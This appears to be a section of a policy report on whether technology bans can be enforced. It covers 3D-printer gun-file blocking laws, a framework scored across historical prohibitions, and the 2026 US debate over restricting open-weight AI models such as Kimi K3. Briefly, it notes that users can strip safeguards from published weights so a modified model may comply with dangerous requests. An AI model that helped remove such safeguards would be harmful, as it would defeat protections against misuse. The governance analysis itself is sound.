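Under the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), software would compare each design with known gun parts before the printer starts. State officials may build a library of gun files and scans of seized guns, and share it with companies developing the software. They would have to keep the library from leaking.

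Before the mandate takes effect, a group of experts has to convene within 90 days and then has a year to recommend standards. Officials then have nine months to issue rules, and the sales ban begins a year after that, according to the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026). If everyone takes the full time allowed, the ban will begin around the middle of 2029. If the experts decide that blocking isn't feasible, the state doesn't have to issue any rules until they change their minds.

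California's law, enacted on 26 September 2026, is weaker than the original proposal. A June version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), would have limited sales to printers on a state list, whose makers had attested that the printers could block gun files. The final law depends on ASTM International, a private standards organisation. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the state must start checking by July 2027 whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, officials have two years to issue guidance or rules. If ASTM hasn't published one by July 2029, the state can stop checking, and the sales ban would have no standard to enforce. As of December 2026, neither state yet required any printer to block gun files.

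Critics doubt that software can recognise a gun part reliably. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026), an article on a 3D-printing news site, argues that the software can detect a part's shape but not its purpose, and questions whether it could tell a gun barrel from a tube. Bill Decker, head of the Association of 3D Printing, told the Associated Press that criminals would alter their designs or print them elsewhere. His association supports both laws, but he said of the technology that "it's not going to work".

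Supporters reply that similar software already exists. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops such software, said that searching by shape is "mature" and ready for this use. That may well be true for finding close copies of known parts, but catching altered designs without also blocking harmless ones is much harder.

Even a very accurate filter would wrongly block many print jobs, because very few jobs are gun parts. Suppose 100 of every 10 million print jobs are gun parts, and the filter catches 99% of them while wrongly blocking 0.1% of everything else. It would stop 99 gun parts and about 10,000 other jobs. Relaxing the filter would reduce those mistakes but let more altered gun designs through.

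A filter could still deter people who download a popular design and press print. ABC News notes that because the two states are so populous, their requirements could set a standard for the whole industry. But the laws apply only to new sales, and people already own millions of printers without a filter.

Like a DVD player's encryption, the filter is also a lock on a machine in the user's home, and it is just as exposed to a class break. New York has asked its experts to recommend safeguards against this. EFF fears that manufacturers would use such safeguards to tie customers to their own products and to monitor what people print. Many owners repair their printers or replace the software for ordinary reasons, and a lock strong enough to stop a gunmaker would probably stop them too. An earlier version of California's bill would have made it a crime to disable the filter to make guns, but legislators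 dropped that clause.

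## What predicts whether enforcement works

American officials could not keep gun design files off the internet, yet China keeps most of its people off foreign websites, even though anyone with a VPN can open them. Both governments were trying to control information, so the most popular explanation of why some prohibitions hold can't account for the difference. That explanation is that governments can control physical things but not information.

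### Physical things and information

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, gave an early version of this rule in a passage that Elon University reproduces. He wrote that "anything copied once will fill the universe", so every effort to restrict copying will fail. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) also argues that code spreads in a way that fissile material does not. Vermeer, who is more careful, thinks rules on information are often necessary but rarely enough, and that effective systems concentrate on physical things that inspectors can monitor.

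At least three cases don't fit the idea that information is harder to restrict than physical objects. Copies of the encryption program PGP spread abroad almost immediately, but few people used it in the 1990s. China's censorship restricts pure information and works on most people. Drones are physical objects, and they have spread even to insurgents.

Easy copying removes only one obstacle to the spread of a technology. People still have to want it, learn to use it and have a suitable machine or connection. Being physical does not make a technology easier to control if its parts are on sale everywhere, as many drone parts are. Information also travels over physical equipment. Vermeer notes that governments gained some control over the internet through this equipment, though the engineers who set the internet's technical standards once refused an American request to make lawful interception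 easier. In *Enforcing Law Online*, Kerr (2007) is persuaded by the argument that governments can enforce their laws on the internet, but finds enforcement more complicated in practice than the argument's proponents suggest.

To predict whether enforcement will work, it helps to ask what each new user still needs after the first copy has leaked, and whether anyone can withhold it. Ten features of a case help answer these questions, though each has at least one exception.

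### Supply

A scarce physical input is a material or part that users need and can't easily buy or make. Whether an input is scarce depends on what the target of the prohibition can produce. North Korea is one of the world's poorest countries, but it had uranium and decades to work, and it made its own plutonium. Most other governments had less success or less interest. AI Safety Fundamentals counts only three of today's nine nuclear powers as having acquired the bomb after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect.

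Having few suppliers helps enforcement because the authorities have fewer parties to sue or persuade, but only when newcomers can't easily join them. Napster was a single company, and closing it achieved little because other programmers could write a substitute. If the suppliers are countries, they also need to apply the same rules. Otherwise, as Rosenthal and Stern point out in a passage excerpted by AI Safety Fundamentals, buyers will buy from whichever country sets the weakest conditions.

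Telegram lost about half its daily audience under Russia's blocks of 2026, even though people could download a new VPN in minutes. Replacement time alone would have predicted that the blocks would fail. But someone who opens a new piracy site replaces the old one for everybody, whereas every Russian had to find a working VPN, and find another when the authorities blocked it. The relevant replacement time is therefore an ordinary user's, which can be much longer than the quickest user's.

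Foreign availability predicts the outcome less well for encryption than for the other technologies. Hoffman and colleagues found hundreds of encryption products outside the United States and reported that development was spreading to more countries, but most foreign users kept whatever encryption came with their American software. A foreign product is a real alternative only for people who will look for it, and most office workers, unlike governments and banks, did not look.

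### Reach and visibility

Authorities can also act through intermediaries within their legal reach. China could give orders to every internet provider in the country when it blocked Instagram, but about half of the active users kept posting through VPNs, most of which the government tolerated. Controlling an intermediary does little if the intermediary can't separate forbidden uses from permitted ones, or if the authorities don't want it to.

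Visibility is the chance that the authorities will notice a violation in time to act. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes a secret nuclear programme that inspectors largely missed because it used undeclared sites and bought equipment abroad. But noticing a violation isn't enough to stop it, since inspectors caught North Korea in a violation more than a decade before its first nuclear test and nobody had an acceptable way to respond.

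Rules can also hold without inspectors if violators fear retaliation. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, also excerpted by AI Safety Fundamentals, notes that Germany and Britain did not use poison gas against each other in the Second World War, while Japan used chemical weapons against China, which had none. He thinks "no gas" helped by being a simple rule, whereas limits on bombing civilians required difficult distinctions and soon broke down.

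### Demand

A lawful substitute gives people a reason to stop looking for the forbidden product. Americans have many paid streaming services but still made billions of visits to piracy sites in 2024, partly because of price and partly because films are scattered across several subscriptions. A substitute has to give people most of what they wanted from the original without defeating the purpose of the rule, as a legal drone would if it could do the same damage as a restricted one.

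Strength of demand is an unreliable predictor of whether enforcement works, though it seems the most obvious one. Strong demand makes people look for a way around a prohibition, but sometimes there isn't one. Iran shut down most of its internet during a war in 2026, when demand for it was very high. Weak demand is also hard to interpret because a prohibition can cause it, as with the students in Beijing who did not miss foreign news until someone paid them to read it.

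AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) describes a stranger exception, geoengineering, which could cool the planet by scattering particles in the upper atmosphere. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even most research. AI Impacts concedes that the benefits would be spread across the world, so it isn't clear that anyone able to act was strongly tempted. The demand that matters is among people who could get the technology and would profit from it.

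### Leakage and collateral damage

Nuclear controls have one of the best records even though they have almost no leakage tolerance, which should make a rule less likely to succeed, other things being equal. Governments try harder to enforce them because even one failure would be so dangerous. They accept inspections, impose sanctions and sometimes bomb one another's nuclear plants, measures they would not take to stop film piracy.

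Even a good enforcement record may be inadequate for AI. AI Impacts points out that two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as risky as one, so limiting their number reduces the risk even if some are built, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world.

A government that tolerates collateral damage, meaning harm to people who were doing nothing forbidden, has more enforcement methods to choose from, but some of them still don't work. Russia accepted plenty of collateral damage in 2018 when it tried and failed to block Telegram. In 2026 it was just as willing to accept damage but had better filtering equipment, and it achieved much more.

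### Scoring the cases

The table shows whether each condition was true for most of a case's targets while the authorities were enforcing the rule. "Yes" means the condition was generally true, "Partly" means it was true for some targets or some of the time, and "No" means it was rarely true. Every condition is worded so that "Yes" should help enforcement. The missile regime has two columns because the same agreement had different results for ballistic missiles and drones. "Censorship" refers mainly to China and Russia, not to complete shutdowns, and "gun files" refers to the American rules on publishing them.

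The verdict "Held" means that most of the group went without the technology while the rule was in force. "Slowed" means that the rule delayed or reduced use, but many people still got the technology. "Routed around" means that most of those who wanted the technology got it at little extra cost. A dash marks a group that the rule was not mainly meant to stop.

| Condition | Encryption | File-sharing | DRM | Censorship | Nuclear weapons | Ballistic missiles | Drones | CoCom | Gun files |
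|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input: use requires a physical item that is hard to get | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Few suppliers: a group small enough to coordinate serves most users | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Slow replacement: a lost source takes a year or more to replace ("Partly" if months) | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
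| Little foreign availability: the authorities can reach nearly all equivalent supply | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
| Intermediaries: users depend on firms the authorities can order to act | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Visibility: the authorities usually notice violations in time to act | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
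| Lawful substitute: a legal alternative satisfies most demand without defeating the rule | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Weak demand: most targets would make little use of the technology anyway | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Leakage tolerance: the rule still works if one attempt in ten succeeds | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
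| Collateral damage: the authorities accept serious harm to bystanders | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| **Verdict: ordinary users** | Held | Slowed | Slowed | Held | – | – | – | – | Routed around |
| **Verdict: determined individuals or groups** | Routed around | Routed around | Routed around | Routed around | Held | – | Routed around | – | Routed around |
| **Verdict: states** | Routed around | – | – | – | Held | Slowed | Routed around | Slowed | – |

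DRM scores only "Partly" for leakage tolerance because a publisher can tolerate many pirates but very few people who break the lock. Demand for nuclear weapons counts as weak because most countries never had a serious programme, though a few wanted a bomb badly. "Held" does not mean that the rule caused the outcome, which is especially doubtful for encryption because few Americans were using it either.

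The conditions for successful enforcement depend on the target. Encryption controls and censorship both held against ordinary users, although neither relied on restricting a scarce input. Most people used whatever their software or their country's websites offered, and the authorities could ignore the minority who didn't. Enforcers of file-sharing rules could have ignored a similar minority, but people wanted films and music enough to keep searching for them.

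Inconvenience rarely stops determined people. The only rule in the table that held against them was one that can't be broken without fissile material, which a small group can't make. States can make it, given time, so controls on states usually delay them. Whether the delay becomes permanent depends on what governments decide in the meantime, which none of the first four conditions covers.

### Earlier attempts

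In *The Futility of Prohibition*, a post on his blog The Technium, Kelly reports finding about 40 cases in the past thousand years in which a country, religious group or culture officially prohibited a technology. A few bans lasted for centuries, including Ming China's on ships for exploration, but he found that later bans were shorter. He concludes that prohibitions "are in effect postponements", because a technology banned in one place will thrive in another.

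Kelly's chart includes only bans that have ended, which would make recent bans look shorter even if the length of bans had not changed. Suppose half of all bans last 20 years and the other half last 200, and someone surveys them in 2000. Every ban that began before 1800 has ended, and their average length is 110 years. Among those that began between 1800 and 1980, only the 20-year bans have ended, so the average is 20. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would not appear on such a chart because it is still in force. Kelly also admits that it is much harder to determine whether bans work while they last. For most policy, that question is more important than how long they last.

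Matthijs Maas reaches a more hopeful conclusion in his Verfassungsblog essay, which looks at technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. His examples include a Soviet forerunner of the internet, radiological "death dust", and a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. In most of these cases, people who could have gone ahead chose not to. That is good evidence that competition doesn't make every technology inevitable, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether a rule can be enforced on people who reject it. Maas thinks restraint was easier when a project took a long time to yield benefits, had no profitable uses along the way and belonged to a single institution, and he expects AI to be harder to restrain in all three respects.

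The two surveys also disagree on basic facts. Kelly says that Japan's shoguns banned guns for a century, and Maas says 250 years.

Vermeer's RAND study compares four technologies on whether they pose security risks, have both military and civilian uses, have high barriers to entry, and involve controllable physical assets. Nuclear technology meets all four criteria, but encryption doesn't meet the last two. The internet was never prohibited, so its history is better evidence of how governments can help a technology develop safely than of whether they can stop one.

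Genetic engineering is Vermeer's most instructive case because it involves the consent of the people being restricted, which is not among the ten conditions. In the 1970s a small community called for a pause over a fairly narrow safety question, and researchers everywhere observed it. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies born from edited embryos. Other researchers had known about the work and did not stop it. By then the field was larger and had more money in it, and the disagreements were about ethics as well as safety. Most of the cases in the table concern people who never agreed to the rule, so they can't show how much consent matters.

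In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe studied arms control across 24 military technologies. They asked how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and if the technology is also widely used, a close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

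The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, and the Soviets refused the inspections needed to tell them apart. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites, so the Americans stopped demanding inspections and the two countries agreed on limits. Civilian and military nuclear plants are still hard to tell apart, but governments accept inspections because they reveal little about a country's other forces. Modern drones are widely used, and military ones are hard to tell from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe found that agreements on technologies of that kind almost always failed. They expect military AI to have the same problem, and suggest regulating what countries do with it instead of what they possess.

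This explains why rivals can or can't reach an agreement, but it is less useful for predicting whether a rule will stop someone who never signed one. Vaynman and Volpe also deliberately left out encryption, components such as microchips, and methods of production. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) uses a longer list of eight dimensions to compare AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and finds AI harder to control on most of them. The author acknowledges that the scores are personal judgements, as any such scores must be. The paper also notes that the ban on biological weapons has no verification system, so even an established treaty can lack something these frameworks treat as essential.

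### Too few cases

If each "Yes" in the table counts for two points and each "Partly" for one, nuclear weapons score 14 out of 20, encryption and CoCom 12 each, and DRM and drones 4 each. These scores appear to fit the outcomes, but anyone scoring the cases already knows how they ended, and it is easy to decide that suppliers were few or demand was weak after learning that a rule held. A fair test would require scoring new cases before their outcomes are known.

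The table also has more conditions than cases. If someone scored nine cases on ten conditions by tossing a coin, at least one condition would have about a 61% chance of matching the outcome in seven or more cases. The conditions are not independent either. File-sharing, DRM and censorship get a "No" on all four supply conditions, and nuclear weapons get a "Yes" on three of them, so the table can't show which of the four matters most.

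The selection of cases is also a problem, because these prohibitions are famous for a dramatic failure, a long struggle or an enormous danger. Rules that quietly worked, or that nobody bothered to enforce, are missing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and reports similar warnings in some of them: history provides no counterfactual, the nuclear age happened only once, and the surviving record may be biased.

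Hatz nevertheless defends such comparisons, arguing that an analogy can supply useful concepts, warn against a policy that failed or make an ambitious proposal worth discussing, even if the two technologies differ greatly. Finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI also teaches us something. This is a good defence of using history to generate ideas, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the chance that a particular rule will hold.

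Comparisons within a single case are better evidence of what makes enforcement work, because more stays the same. Russia tried to block the same app twice, with better equipment and a domestic substitute the second time. German and American authorities closed two large piracy services within a year of each other, and the closure that removed the files had more effect than the one that removed only links. The missile regime applied the same rules to ballistic missiles and drones, but controlled drones much less successfully because they needed fewer specialised parts and had more willing sellers. Other things differed in each pair, but far fewer than between a uranium plant and a pirated film.

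## Open-weight models: can their release be restricted?

Developers of open-weight models give the first copy away on purpose, as the publishers of PGP and the Liberator pistol did. Governments can do little about copies already in circulation, but they have more influence over models that have not yet been released and over the companies that run the largest ones for other people. In the summer of 2026, the US government considered using that influence against Chinese developers.

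### The dispute over Kimi K3

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model in the world, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that it came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Moonshot did not release the weights until 27 July, so the debate in Washington went on for about a week and a half before the public could download them.

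Officials had been considering action against Chinese labs since 2025, when the Commerce Department looked at adding several of them to its Entity List. Americans need a licence to export to firms on that list. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

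Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived plans to restrict Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese labs, and a White House official accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Lawfare notes that making companies liable for hosting Chinese models was also under discussion. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials were weighing cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchasing, which would discourage companies from using the models without banning them.

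On 24 July the technology industry replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 230 companies and organisations signed. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues against prohibition, saying that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure. Nvidia, Meta and Google signed. So did OpenAI, although two days earlier Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had grouped it with the critics of open models.

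Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company post that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, which it could do in secret. He also worries that people will use open models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks banning American businesses from using the models would do nothing to stop such attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would rather restrict chip sales, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

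Critics suspected commercial motives. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that closer scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found it odd that an industry facing lawsuits for training on pirated books objects when others train on its outputs. It also argued that Anthropic, which sells to the US government and military, objects to the wrong state having powerful AI. The firm said this may be good American policy but is not a safety argument.

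Supporters of open models have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run these models and has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

The letter and Amodei also disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. Neither side has measured this balance, which may well differ in computer security, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within hours of finding it.

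### The case that restriction is futile

The argument against trying to restrict open models usually rests on four premises: nobody can recall published weights, copies are free, foreign developers will publish anyway, and users will ignore the rules.

Published weights can't be recalled, just as the files for the Liberator, a 3D-printed gun, couldn't be, so a government has to act before publication. Khawam (2026) suggests this in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, which argues that export controls can still work at the right choke points. Restricting the next model may still be useful after the last one is out, unless the two are equally dangerous.

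Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, even though the files are very large. A 500-gigabyte model takes about 11 hours to download over a connection of 100 megabits a second. Running the model also requires hardware, which does not get cheaper when someone copies the file.

The strongest objection to a purely American rule is that foreign developers could still publish open-weight models. The rule would delay public access to a given capability only until one of them released an equally good model. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, so the rule would not have delayed access to the most advanced open-weight capabilities. Just Security argues that shutting down American open models would not slow China and would lead governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere to build on Chinese ones.

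Still, this premise is a forecast about a few Chinese companies, and their government could order them to stop releasing open-weight models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) finds that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control. In a speech on 17 July, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and ensuring that AI is secure and controllable. If a Chinese open model caused serious harm inside China, Beijing might change its mind faster than Washington could.

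Whether users would comply with a ban depends on who they are. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reports that downloadable weights could make an outright American ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is plausible for individuals with their own computers. A bank or hospital has lawyers, auditors and a lot to lose, so it would probably comply even if it were unlikely to be caught.

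A survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner is evidence to the contrary. In 2025, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their employer had prohibited. But the question was about public AI tools in general, and the figure includes organisations that only suspected such use. An employee who opens a prohibited chatbot in a browser also takes a much smaller step than a company that builds a product on an illegal model.

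### Running a trillion weights

The main reply to the futility argument is that a large model is of little use without large machines. While a model runs, its weights normally have to sit in fast memory. Their size in bytes is the number of weights (also called parameters) times the bits used for each, divided by eight. Users can round the weights to 4 bits each, which saves space but lowers quality somewhat. At 4 bits each, one trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the model needs additional memory for each conversation.

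At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card, which has 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model takes 500 gigabytes, so it needs at least seven Nvidia H100s, widely used data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. In practice that means an eight-chip server, which costs a few hundred thousand dollars.

Newer designs reduce the computation a model needs more than the memory it needs. Beam, which Reflection AI released in October 2026, has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each query. All 501 billion must still be available, which takes about 250 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. But because each query uses so few, a user willing to wait longer for answers can keep most of the parameters in slower, cheaper memory.

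Most people and many companies that want to use the largest models therefore have to go through a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers or rents servers to others. Renting eight data-centre chips costs tens of dollars an hour, which won't deter a criminal group. But the group has to deal with a company that takes payment, keeps records and can close accounts, although a host in another country may not cooperate. Governments can buy their own servers, so this barrier does little to stop them.

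The hardware barrier also shrinks over time. Vinicius Santana Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a Stanford estimate that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Part of such a decline comes from smaller models matching older, larger ones. If the smallest model with a particular ability halved in size every year, an ability that requires a 500-gigabyte model today would require one of about 31 gigabytes in four years, which would fit on a gaming graphics card.

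### Four kinds of ban

"Banning open models" can mean at least four policies, which bind different people.

| Ban on | Who has to obey | Likely effect | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Developers within the government's reach | New domestic models stay closed | Foreign developers publish instead |
| Hosting | Download sites and companies that run models for others | Large models become harder to get and use | Foreign hosts, file-sharing, private servers |
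| Commercial use | Companies and their suppliers | Most firms switch to permitted models | Renamed or modified models |
| Possession | Everyone | Cautious people delete their copies | Private copies that nobody sees |

A ban on publication is the easiest restriction to enforce domestically, because few developers can afford to train a leading model and the authorities know who they are. An export control would have much the same effect as a ban, since anyone abroad can download a public file. An article in Just Security argues that such a control would end open access by requiring developers to check their customers' identities, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule covered the weights of some closed models but exempted published ones, according to the LessWrong post *The Open-Weight Paradox*. In May 2025, the Trump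 administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Hosting bans target intermediaries, which are visible and usually obey the law. They would restrict a trillion-parameter model more than site blocking restricts films, because someone who finds the file elsewhere still needs a server to run it. But a ban would also remove hosts that could watch for misuse, leaving determined users on servers that nobody monitors. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) makes the related point that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to stop abuse. Governments could use that position by requiring hosts to check their customers and report attacks.

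Limits on commercial use have advanced furthest, mainly through government purchasing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, section 1532 of that law bars the Defense Department from using AI systems from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but allows waivers for research and some security work.

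Zhou describes two proposals that would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October 2026, would stop all federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 names ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It also covers "derivative models", meaning those made from a restricted model by further training, compression or merging.

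Proving that one model is derived from another is hard, but a contractor still has to worry about losing its federal business and about lying to the government. Zhou expects some companies to avoid Chinese models altogether rather than keep separate products for government and private customers. Many American software firms likewise chose to sell a single product under the encryption rules. Purchasing limits can therefore keep Chinese models out of much of the American government and its suppliers but, as Amodei's argument implies, they don't stop criminals from using them.

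The Entity List's effect on commercial use is less clear. SiliconANGLE says that listing a Chinese lab would effectively have banned American companies from using its models without a licence. But the list restricts what Americans send to a listed firm, and a company that downloads a public file from a third party could argue that it has sent the firm nothing. Financial sanctions would be broader, though they too work best against people who need to pay the lab or sign a contract with it.

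Brookings opposes a ban on Chinese models for economic reasons. It compares a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices, and argues that bans invite retaliation and reduce the incentive to innovate.

A ban on possessing model weights would be the hardest to enforce, because it would cover every private computer and the authorities would rarely see a violation. New South Wales bans possession of files for printing guns, and people there still print them. A possession law could add to the punishment of someone caught planning an attack, but it would also criminalize researchers and hobbyists who had downloaded the weights legally. None of the main American proposals of 2026 included a ban on possession.

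### Where matters stood in December

By early December 2026, no general American ban on Chinese open-weight models had taken effect. Zhou reports that as of mid-October the government had not put any of the labs on the Entity List over distillation. In November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six other firms to the list. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the official reason was the risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, which is unrelated to publishing weights.

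Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill that would give the government a broader power, according to a September Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

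Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies whose models the bill would cover. These companies mostly keep their best models closed, so the bill would mainly affect hosted models unless one of them published its weights. It could not stop Moonshot from publishing in China. The government had already shown that it could act quickly against a closed model in June, when it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to two models.

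Tech Policy Press thinks the industry's campaign proved less than its supporters believed. It agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt open models from requirements to reduce risk, since their ordinary use, like that of closed models, can cause foreseeable harm.

### Whether weights are speech

An American ban on publishing weights would also face a constitutional challenge. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people misread Bernstein's encryption case as "code is speech", when it means only that code can be speech. Programmers write source code partly for one another to read, but even an expert cannot read a model's billions of weights, and their main use is to make a computer do something.

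Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. Rozenshtein allows some exceptions, such as when someone publishes weights to protest regulation. The government would then need an important reason to restrict them, unrelated to suppressing the message. People may also have a right to use AI models, but most use them through hosted services and don't need the weights.

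Paradis (2024) replies in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that Rozenshtein confuses instructions with data. The algorithms that run a language model are instructions, which governments can regulate fairly freely. The weights are data that represent an enormous body of writing, and people choose what goes into it and how much each part counts. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that selecting and arranging other people's speech is itself expression.

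On this view, a law against publishing language models would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Paradis argues that it doesn't matter whether people can read the weights, since nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either. Laws have sometimes passed the narrow-tailoring test when national security was at stake, so Paradis doesn't think the test would make regulation impossible.

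The comparison with a disc is weaker than it looks because a disc plays back what somebody recorded, while a model produces text that nobody chose, as Paradis partly acknowledges. The Third Circuit's ruling on gun files also supports Rozenshtein's argument, because it denies protection to purely functional code. But the ruling also takes context into account, so researchers who exchange weights to study them might do better than Defense Distributed did.

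Other legal writers are also divided. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, though it warns that restricting open release would raise the problem of prior restraint. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the right to receive information protects what AI models produce. That argument could protect Americans who want a Chinese model, even if its developer has no constitutional rights in the United States. The Supreme Court protected Americans' access to foreign material in 1965, when it struck down a law that made them ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a model's outputs are not messages from one person to another, but accepts that some laws on weights or outputs could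 be unconstitutional.

Vagle (2026) considers the question open in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system, whatever the answer. Bernstein's case suggests that these protections should include clear limits on officials' discretion, firm deadlines and a right of appeal to a judge. The Senate draft would at least provide the appeal. The dispute hardly affects limits on government purchases, because the government is generally free to decide which software it buys.

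### Whether restriction displaces risk

Gomes argues that restricting open models could make the world less safe even if the restrictions partly work. People who lose access to a model may turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody can audit what they do. Gomes doesn't think this is inevitable, because more people would stay where auditors could see them if governments also offered an alternative, such as subsidised, monitored cloud services.

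The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites chip smuggling, the Gartner survey and the growth of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models that hosted more than two million by 2025, but none of these measures what happens when a government restricts weights. Chip smuggling shows that some buyers evade export controls, but not how many others give up. After Britain blocked The Pirate Bay, few of the lost visits went to other torrent sites. If open models were restricted, a much larger share of users could move to alternatives, since one download can serve a user for years, but not necessarily all of them would.

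Gomes has better evidence on whom restrictions would hurt. Research cited in the paper found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of which offer the graphics chips that AI needs. In other countries, running a smaller open model on an ordinary server may be the only way for a ministry or university to use AI without sending its data abroad. Gomes would rather leave the weights open and build controls into the chips that run them, but those controls would not affect chips people already own.

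### Control before release

Publishing a model can't be undone, so the best time to reduce its risks is beforehand. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes several levels of openness, with a risk assessment before publication to decide which level suits a model. *Responsibility follows control* compares this to road safety, where carmakers must meet safety standards and drivers need a licence. Its approach would rarely block a release.

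An open model needs more demanding tests than a closed one, because users can remove the safeguards in published weights. A model that refuses a dangerous request during testing may comply after someone modifies it, so testers need to find out what it can do. The developer of a closed model can also correct a mistake after release.

Developers can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models remained just as good at unrelated tasks and strongly resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of further training. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, for instance through a search tool. The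 models were also small, so the result may not hold for a model the size of Kimi K3.

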